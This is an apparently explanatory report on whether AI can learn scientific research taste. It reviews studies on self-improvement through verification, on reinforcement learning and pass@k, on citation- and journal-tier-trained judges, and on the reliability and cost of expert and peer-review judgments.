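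### Recognizing better answers than one can produce

A model may also be able to improve without a teacher if it judges answers better than it writes them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it by comparing the chance that a single answer from the model is correct with the chance that the answer is correct when a verifier picks one of n answers. If the second is higher, the model can improve by training on the verifier's choices.

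*Mind the Gap* (2024) sets out conditions for this kind of self-improvement. The model's answers have to vary, since a verifier can't choose among identical ones, and the verifier's scores have to carry information about quality. A gap between generation and verification is likely wherever checking an answer is easier than producing it.

The verifier can be as simple as a majority vote over the model's own answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions many times each. It is right 70% of the time on six of them and 20% of the time on the other four, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. A single answer is right 50% of the time on average, while the majority answer is right on six of the ten questions. Training on the majority answers can raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. The improvement then stops, and the model always gets the other four questions wrong, where it used to be right 20%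 of the time.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes such training as sharpening, which means shifting a model's output toward the answers it rates highest. A model can have "hidden knowledge" in the sense that it would rate a good answer highly but rarely produces one, because searching all possible texts for one takes too much computation. Sharpening does this search during training, so the model can later give the answer directly. It adds no information about the world, and it helps only on tasks where the model's confidence correlates with the quality of its answers.

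*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes a sceptical view of self-improvement for a related reason. A model can easily generate proposals for changing itself, but judging whether a change is an improvement requires a criterion that is more than resemblance to what the model already produces. Automatic checks provide such a criterion for proofs and code, but not for choosing research problems.

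### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

When a model trains on automatic checks, it may learn to solve new problems or just become more reliable at problems it could already solve now and then. Researchers have argued about this since early 2025. They usually measure it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

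pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argued that a model trained with reinforcement learning finds only solutions that its base model, the model before that training, could already produce. It also found that the range of problems the model could solve often shrank during training. Imitating a stronger teacher, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

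*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this question by question, with up to thousands of attempts at each. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once. Both models solved another 2,388. Training greatly improved reliability on some tasks, including a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, where a trained model succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model. Both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On a counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40% for the base model.

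A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in principle it can produce any solution. But if a correct solution turns up only once in a billion attempts, training will in practice never encounter it and so can't reinforce it.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to the way developers usually train. A typical run makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't add to what the model can solve, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. In one of their runs, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

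They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This can work only if training penalizes failed attempts outright, because comparing them with the group's average gives no signal when all of them fail.

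Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed the same problem with a teacher's help. They identified problems that a model could barely solve, or just failed to solve, in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave the model worked solutions to 20 of these problems and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. Because the solutions came from a teacher, the experiment doesn't show that a model can overcome this limit unaided. It suggests that a few dozen demonstrations can help considerably if they cover problems where the model has just begun to fail. Human experts could write such demonstrations too.

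A model can also go beyond what it was shown by combining skills it already has. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a model gets each right one time in ten. It would find the whole proof once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raised its success rate on each step to 90%, it would find the proof in about 35% of attempts, without ever having seen a ten-step proof. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on problems made by joining two others raised a small model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle could solve versions with more numbers and with unfamiliar solution structures.

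But recombination has limits. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved models' individual mathematical skills, while their accuracy on problems that required a qualitatively new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

Agents that use tools may have more room to improve, because they take in new information as they work. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where it must find the director before it can search for the nationality. After reinforcement learning, the agent solved five questions out of 100 that the base model had failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model had solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence is stronger in the comparison with a model trained on expert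 demonstrations of the same tasks, where the agent solved nine questions that this model could not and failed only one that it could.

Two further results show how small the change can be. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level word problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Another 2,000 training steps did, however, produce a modest gain in reasoning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to competition problems and replaced a word, or part of one, wherever the trained model ranked a different one higher. Replacing about 4% of the text recovered 90.5% of the benefit of training. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%, whereas sharpening its output without the trained model's help brought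 no gain on these problems. Most of what training added was a small number of choices about how to proceed, and the base model could carry out the rest.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how much the base model limits its successor depends on the model, the task and the length of training. The evidence fits this conclusion, but most of it comes from small open models and problems with known answers.

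For frontier judgment, how reliably a model gives the right answer may matter more than whether it can ever give it. A base model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt was right. A program can check the answers to a competition problem, but no program can pick the best of 256 replies when a laboratory asks which of ten untested ideas to pursue, so the first reply has to be good. Reinforcement learning is good at improving first replies, but it needs a reward, and an untested idea doesn't have one until somebody tries it or grades it.

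## Can the published record teach a model research taste?

Millions of ideas that researchers pursued have a rough grade in the published record, though untested ideas have none. The grade comes from how often other researchers cited the resulting paper and from the prestige of the journal that published it. Citations and journal rankings are proxy labels, recorded quantities that stand in for the quality one wants to measure, and they cost very little to collect. In 2026, one research team trained models on citations and another trained models on journal rankings. Both concluded that AI can learn scientific taste this way.

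### Training a judge on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. This definition leaves out designing experiments and interpreting their results. They call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback because the training signal comes from researchers' responses to papers rather than from paid annotators.

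The team started with 2.1 million preprints posted up to 2024. They paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date, since older papers and papers in crowded fields collect more citations. They kept a pair only if their citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, more than four fifths of them in physics.

In training, a model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. A program checks this judgment against the citation counts and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method is otherwise the same as in mathematical training, with eight attempts at each pair.

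The team tested the resulting model, Scientific Judge, on 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least 50%. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the right paper both times, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best version, which has 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% with training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%. The difference of 11 pairs could easily be chance. In computer science, GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 87.5% against 83.5%.

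Some of the improvement has little to do with science. The smallest model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but 5.3% is far worse than guessing, so before training it must often have chosen a paper by its position on the page.

The 30-billion-parameter judge also improved on papers and measures that were not part of its training:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
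| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The 2025 papers matter most, because a model's training data may include how older papers were later received. When the judge chose a paper about Open3D, a software library, one of its stated reasons was that the library already had more than 10,000 citations. Its base model can't have been trained on such information about papers that appeared after its release. On 194 pairs of those papers, training the judge still raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%.

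To test how well a judge does in unseen fields, the team trained a separate one only on computer science. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. The ICLR result looks better than it is because the team used only the top and bottom tenth of submissions. The typical pair was about six points apart on a ten-point scale, so the judge only had to tell admired papers from weak ones.

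### A generator rewarded for winning

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, as the reward model for an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. No citation count exists for a paper that nobody has written, so the ideas compete with each other. The generator proposes eight follow-ups, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its win rate:

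rᵢ = Σ s(i, j) / (G − 1), summed over every other idea j

where G is the number of ideas and s(i, j) is 1 if idea i beats idea j and 0 if it loses.

Suppose a judge compares four ideas in pairs, and each idea's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D, so their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The average is 1/2, so training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. The average would be 1/2 for any four ideas, good or bad. The generator therefore learns which of its ideas the judge prefers, but not whether any of them is worth doing.

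To evaluate the generator, the team had three other models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) vote between its ideas and those of the same model before training. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the comparisons, and 83.0% when the starting papers dated from after the training period. It also won an average of 54.2% against ideas from the three voting models, up from 30.3% before training, but it still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won.

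Most of this improvement did not depend on citations. When the team rewarded the generator for ideas preferred by an ordinary language model that had never trained on citation data, the generator still won 73.0% of comparisons with its earlier self. Citation training therefore accounts for 8.5 of the 31.5 percentage points above an even split, or 12.5 of 33 points on the later papers.

One of the starting papers was *The Invisible Leash*, which found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Before the generator was trained, it proposed making the base model's answers more varied before reinforcement learning begins. After training, it proposed a bonus during reinforcement learning for promising solutions that the model would rarely produce. All three voting models chose the second idea, mainly because other researchers could adopt it more easily.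 Gemini 3 Pro also called it "better-branded". Both ideas are reasonable, and nobody has tried either. The abstracts still report successful experiments because the generator writes them as if the work were finished.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carry out any of the ideas. They defend the three-model vote by showing that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But those papers had very different citation counts, whereas two follow-ups to the same paper may be nearly equal in merit. They also asked the voters which paper would have more citations, the same question the generator's reward was based on. The generator was bound to do well if the voters and the judge had the same ideas about what gets cited.

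### Training on journal tiers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations as a training signal because they take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and aren't available to a reviewer judging a new idea. They instead used what they call institutional traces, the record of which journals published which work. They sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited). They assigned the 19 management journals to tiers themselves, and for the other fields they combined experts' nominations with published rankings.

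A language model reduced each article to a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. One pitch is for a study of whether recruiters think less of applicants who list video gaming on a résumé than of those who list volleyball. It includes the theory behind the question, an outline of the experiment and the expected contribution. The task is to predict the tier of the journal that published the article. A quarter of the test pitches come from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

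The team fine-tuned small models (trained existing models further) on 2,094 to 5,593 labelled pitches per field. The best model in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Training three models in all eight fields cost about $80 in OpenAI fees and took 72 hours of graphics-processor time.

Management is the only field with a human comparison. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members rated eight pitches each, and 174 junior researchers rated about 15 each.

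| Evaluator, on management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Best of 11 leading models from March 2026 | 38.8% |
| Experts, individual average | 36.2% |
| Mean of the 11 leading models | 31.1% |

The expert vote is less reliable than it appears, because each pitch received only 3.2 expert ratings on average and 31 of the 120 pitches ended in a tie, which the team left out. Junior researchers gave each pitch about 21 ratings. When the team simulated junior panels as small as the expert ones, the juniors' accuracy fell from 40.8% to 36.1%, so a larger panel of experts might have scored a few points higher. But it would probably not have caught up with the pair of fine-tuned models, which scored 62.9% on the 89 pitches without a tie.

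A more serious problem is that the experts were judging quality, while the model was predicting the journal's tier. The survey question for experts was "how would you rate the quality of this research idea?", and an answer counted as correct if it matched the journal's tier. An editor who saw a good idea in a pitch from a minor journal was marked wrong. The model had been trained on 4,479 examples of how pitches correspond to tiers. The leading general-purpose models had the same disadvantage as the experts. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, though a quarter of the pitches belonged there.

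In a different test, the team removed much of this disadvantage by showing models two pitches at a time and asking which was better, so the models no longer had to know where one tier ends and the next begins. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 84.3% of 300 pairs, compared with 78.7% for GPT-5.2, 77.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 76.0% for GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning. General-purpose models could therefore rank the pitches fairly well without special training. Much of what fine-tuning added on the four-tier test was probably knowledge of where the field separates the tiers.

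### Confidence and the failure of reasoning

In all eight fields, each of the three fine-tuned models gave its answers higher probabilities, on average, when it was right than when it was wrong. On the tenth of pitches where a model was most confident, it was right 94.6% of the time on average, though in management a tenth is only 12 pitches. The experts' confidence ratings did not reliably distinguish their correct answers from their mistakes. Gong and colleagues suggest using the models for triage, so that confident predictions pass quickly and human reviewers spend their time on the rest.

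For this purpose a model only has to rank its predictions correctly. For it to be well calibrated, the answers it gives a 70% probability must also be right 70% of the time. The best-calibrated of the three models missed this standard by an average of 9 percentage points across the fields, while GPT-5.5, which had no fine-tuning, missed it by 63. But the model that was most accurate in management missed it by 36 points in that field, the worst result of any fine-tuned model, so its stated probabilities can't be taken at face value.

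The fine-tuned models output a tier without reasoning first. The team also used reinforcement learning on the same management data to train models to reason before answering, and these reached only 40.3%. Gong and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that taste is tacit. If experts can't put their standards into words, a model may do better to learn them from examples than to build a verbal argument for each verdict. GPT-5.5's results fit this explanation, since extra reasoning lowered its accuracy across the eight fields from 32.3% to 31.2%.

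There are more ordinary explanations as well. Direct fine-tuning supplies the right answer for every pitch, whereas reinforcement learning only scores the answers that the model happens to try. The scoring may also have encouraged caution. The reward was 1 for the correct tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and 0 otherwise, provided that the answer agreed with the model's reasoning. Suppose a model has no idea which tier is right. The average reward for answering "strong", which has two neighbours, is

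0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40

whereas "exceptional", which has one neighbour, earns 0.325. An unsure model should therefore answer with a middle tier, but the final test gave no credit for near misses.

Scientific Judge was also trained with reinforcement learning and reasoning, and it improved a lot. But it had about 160 times as many examples, and its task was easier because it only had to choose between two papers. So the management result is evidence against one training setup, and reasoning may still help a model judge research.

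### What the labels measure

Both labels reflect more than the quality of the idea. Gong and colleagues point out that poor execution can land a strong idea in a minor journal, and excellent methods can carry a modest idea into a top one. Even a perfect judge of ideas would therefore score below 100%.

Citations have a similar problem. One test pair in the citation study consists of a new benchmark for image-recognition systems and an overview of YOLOv11, a popular object-detection program. The 30-billion-parameter judge chose the benchmark, reasoning that a new test and a new method contribute more than a description of somebody else's software. Many scientists would agree, but the overview had more citations, so the choice counted as wrong and would have earned a reward of 0 in training. The researchers' description of the released 4-billion-parameter judge, OpenMOSS's *SciJudge-4B-2605*,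 as a model that predicts which of two papers "has higher citation impact" is more modest than their paper's title.

Another objection to journal tiers is that many journals specialize. In psychology, the strong tier has only four journals, including the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*. The limited tier includes the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology* and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*. A model could learn to rate a pitch about green spaces above one about pregnancy or prayer without considering their merit. This might help explain why accuracy was highest in psychology.

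Gong and colleagues reply that if superficial cues were enough, the models would have done better than chance before fine-tuning. But the models had not yet been shown which subjects belonged to which tier. When the researchers named journals in the prompt, leading models began matching pitches to journals by topic and style, so the team excluded that version from its main comparison. The models also transferred poorly between fields. Those trained on management averaged 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, while models trained on each field's own journals averaged 65%. A general sense of what makes a question interesting should have carried over better. A fairer test would compare pitches on the same subject from journals in different tiers.

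Hullman (2026) accepts automated checks for basic integrity, such as whether a paper's citations are real, but argues that the signals of quality a machine can detect are not well enough justified to serve as general measures of good science. Developers of tests for research taste still rely on such signals. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) grades models against an index computed from publication data, using the same weights for mathematics as for medicine. A model trained on proxy labels could do well on such a test just by being good at predicting proxies.

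### Taste or fashion?

A model trained on past success may learn what is popular. Scientific Judge's written reasoning contains direct evidence of this. It picked a report on Google's Gemini 2.5 models over a tool for extracting information from documents partly because of the report's "brand power". It picked a paper on training language models over one on formal verification because the first subject was fashionable. Both predictions were correct, since fashion influences citations.

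To control for an author's fame, Tong and colleagues assembled 541 pairs of papers that shared a computer scientist as an author and came from the same quarter of the same year. Another 245 pairs covered closely related topics. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in these tests, about as much as the larger judge gained on the 2025 papers. The judge must therefore have learned to do more than pick famous people and popular subjects. These controls can't rule out that it picks the more fashionable of two approaches to the same subject.

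The tests on 2025 papers don't rule it out either. The researchers define a paper's impact as all the citations it will ever receive, but they counted citations in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 18 months old. Early citations go mostly to work that fits what other people are already doing.

Gong's team has better evidence that some of what its models learned is durable. They trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from the second half of 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. It kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, although it placed far too many pitches in the top tier, which the researchers attribute to rising standards. A model that had learned only the fashions in management research should have lost more of its advantage in five years. But a journal's preferred subjects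 and style of argument can last for decades, and a model that had learned only those would pass the same test.

The team also cut the pitches to 40 to 60 words, which removed most of the theoretical language. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but that of its smallest version, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The two had scored similarly on full pitches, so a high score can depend heavily on wording.

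### The community's verdict and the frontier

Both teams could answer that taste means the community's verdict. Tong and colleagues cite the philosopher David Hume's view that competent critics could set a standard of taste by agreeing with one another. Gong and colleagues argue that a field's journals collectively reflect standards that no single reviewer can state, which would explain how a model could outperform editors who agree with one another barely more often than chance. Chess models surpassed the players they learned from in a similar way. But citation counts aren't limited to competent critics, as Hume required, because they include everyone who used a software library and mentioned it in a footnote.

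Scientific Judge went beyond its training record in a limited sense. Its training pairs stopped at 2024, yet it predicted fairly well how researchers would receive papers that appeared after its base model's release. But it predicted only what other scientists would cite. A frontier expert would judge whether a paper's central idea is right or will prove fruitful. The two judgments agree whenever the community is right, which may be most of the time.

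Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model judges the exceptions. Suppose that in 2 of every 100 pairs, the field overlooks the more important paper for ten years. A judge that always sides with the field's first reaction gets both wrong but loses only two percentage points of accuracy. A laboratory would value a researcher for getting those two right. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit the journals' documented preference for incremental work over novel work, so the models' mistakes could well be concentrated in such pairs.

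Like the published record, both datasets also lack failed and abandoned ideas. Every pitch in the journal study, even in the lowest tier, became a published article, but a laboratory choosing among ten ideas needs to know which will fail. Ranking finished papers is also easier than proposing good ones, and model proposals still rarely match what researchers go on to publish, according to *IdeaTaste* (2026).

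A cheap model that predicts the research community's verdict can still be useful for sorting thousands of machine-generated ideas before anyone spends money on them. Developers could use existing data to test whether such a model can do more. They could train it only on text and citations from before 2010, then show it pairs of later papers in which the paper with fewer citations after two years had more after ten, and ask which had more after ten. A model that had learned only the field's first reaction would be wrong more than half the time.

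## How reliable and how costly are experts' own judgments?

Experts can judge an idea before anyone has tried it, so a company that pays for their judgments doesn't have to wait for citations or rely on a journal's prestige. But a model learns little from judgments that depend mostly on which expert gave them, and if experts favour ideas that later fail, the model learns to favour similar ideas. Researchers have found evidence of both problems.

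### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which first required establishing how much human researchers agree. The team, from Anthropic and its fellowship program, collected 93 proposals that researchers had written for the fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 then inferred questions that might have motivated them. The team chose 45 questions, including some of its own, and had the model write three new proposals for each, 135 in all.

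Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety then judged the proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question and scored each from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements before revising its scores.

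The team measured how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The team's main result is the rise from 53% for all solo judgments to 68% for strongly confident judgments after discussion. Discussion alone did not make the judgments more reliable, but it seems to have helped researchers recognize which of their opinions deserved confidence. Researchers were strongly confident in only about a fifth of the comparisons after discussion.

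Agreement of 53% is barely distinguishable from guessing, but the judgments could still contain some information. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers independently identify it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two researchers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a 53% agreement rate on two-way choices implies that each is right about 62% of the time. Averaging many judgments would help if the errors were independent. In a test with only 44 comparisons, averaging the solo scores of discussion partners did not improve agreement.

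### Where the 77% comes from

For the final benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. The two proposals in a pair could answer different questions. These criteria produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

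Often no researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team compared scores from different people. For example, suppose proposal A is labeled better than proposal B. Two outside researchers gave A scores of 4 and 2, and two others gave B scores of 3 and 2. Of the four possible comparisons, A wins two, B wins one and one is a tie. The team ignores ties, so agreement with the label is two out of three. Across the 85 pairs that produced a usable comparison, agreement was 77%.

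This method probably understates agreement a little, because one person may give a 3 where another would give a 4. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals. But the 77% estimate could also be too high, because the team used the same judgments to calculate it and to check that its filters worked.

The figure also depends on which pairs are dropped and on a few proposals and researchers. Other ways of choosing the pairs to drop gave estimates from 70% to 82%. Without the four most frequent proposals, 52 pairs remained, and human agreement on them was about 70%. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so a model's score largely reflects how well it matches their preferences.

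### How the models did

Of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 at 58%. Several strong models were near chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 (51%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (48%). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41%, and Anthropic's small, older Haiku 4.5 scored 56%.

With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Someone guessing at random would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, so the best of 19 independent guessers would do so about half the time. Fable 5's first place is therefore weak evidence of skill. Its score also rose with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest, which is better evidence. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

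Small changes in presentation could have large effects. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the team averaged over both orders to reduce this effect. For the main results, models predicted a particular researcher's preference. When the team asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

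Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it. Researchers and models were told to judge the idea itself, since all the proposals answered their questions well enough. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations were based mainly on which answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

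Critics have objected that neither side had enough time or help. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including time discussing it with a colleague. The models saw only the proposals and instructions, reasoned fairly briefly and had no partner to argue with. A model can consider both sides of an argument by itself, but among the models the team examined closely, only Fable 5 clearly benefited from more reasoning.

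Short reviews can also miss differences between ideas. In a separate comparison without discussion, researchers preferred model-written proposals to human ones about half the time. But they agreed with each other only about half the time, so the result doesn't show that the proposals were equally good. The team also entered two model-written proposals in a real selection meeting for the fellowship without telling the judges. One finished last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

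Models released since then may score differently. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.5 beats human experts at designing experiments for a given problem. But in political science, the newest models mostly fail to pick better questions than a leading researcher did, according to *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026).

### An hour for each label

Each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring the proposals for five questions and 60 minutes discussing them. The 45 questions made nine such groups, with four researchers for each, so the total was

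9 × 4 × 2.5 hours = 90 hours

That is about one hour of expert time for each of the benchmark's 92 pairs, not counting the time needed to recruit researchers and prepare proposals. Tong and colleagues trained their citation judge on 720,341 pairs. At that rate, experts would need about 350 working years of 2,000 hours to label that many pairs. At $150 an hour, near the top of the usual advertised range for specialists, the labels would cost about $106 million.

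A large AI company could afford this, but finding the people would be harder, because the work would occupy 350 experienced researchers for a year and AI safety is a small field. Those researchers would also have to stop doing the research that keeps their judgment current.

A useful dataset could be much smaller. Gong and colleagues trained their journal models on a few thousand pitches per field. At TASTE's rate, 5,000 pairs would take about two and a half working years and cost roughly $730,000.

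The cost per pair also falls when each researcher scores more proposals. A researcher who scores 30 proposals implicitly compares 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, although many pairs would have scores too close to use. Those pairs contain less information than 435 separate judgments because they all come from the same 30 scores.

### Two committees, the same papers

Conference reviewers have more time and more information, because they judge finished work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the committees disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers.

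Most submissions are fairly easy to reject, so the overall rate makes the committees look more consistent than they were on good papers. Each accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%

of them. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%.

The committees agreed even less about the best work. One chose 29 papers for prominent presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, which is only slightly more than expected by chance. The committees also considered what would interest a broad audience. Still, a laboratory that wants the best few ideas out of a hundred needs this kind of judgment.

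Discussion had little effect here too. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before authors replied and reviewers talked, and 0.586 afterward.

When the organizers asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, 48% of responses described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. In another 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the respondent thought the other committee had been right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious flaw that the other missed. Even co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

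Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed about 6,000 scores from the 2014 conference. They divided each score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general strictness + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

After scores were corrected for each reviewer's strictness, about half of the remaining variation came from judgments that reviewers shared and about half from their personal views. If a reward model were trained on single reviews, much of the variation it was fitted to would therefore reflect differences between reviewers. Averaging several reviews of each paper would reduce that share.

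Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether reviewers' scores predicted a paper's influence seven years later. They found no significant correlation between scores and citations among 414 accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect and may partly explain why they found none in that group.

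### Ratings before and after the work

An untested idea is harder to judge than a finished paper. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes the design of an earlier study that compared 49 proposals from people with 49 from a language model. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the model's ideas as more novel.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out randomly chosen ideas from that study, 19 from people and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each spent about 100 hours and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers judged the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

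| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They ended up behind the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. The larger fall in their scores is much less likely to be due to chance.

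One cause was that the first reviewers had to assume an idea would work. One wrote that a proposal would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was "pretty hard to predict". The AI proposals also included plans that were difficult to carry out. One called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which helped make reviewers enthusiastic. The researcher who ran the project used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human checks. Similar changes affected six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas did not change the main result.

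*IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that carrying out an idea tests both the idea and the skill of whoever carries it out. A difference in skill probably doesn't explain the fall here, since reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and for following the original plan. But the study covers only ways of prompting language models, and newer models may propose more practical ideas.

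Within each group, ideas' overall scores beforehand correlated only weakly with their scores afterwards (0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas). The samples were too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

For training, the difference between the two groups matters more than these weak correlations. A reward model trained on the first set of ratings would have learned to score the AI ideas higher. More reviewers would have made that ranking more certain without correcting it, because the reviewers shared the same mistake. Avoiding that mistake took about 4,400 hours for 43 results, roughly 100 times as much expert time per result as TASTE needed per label.

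### Mistakes, values and uncertainty

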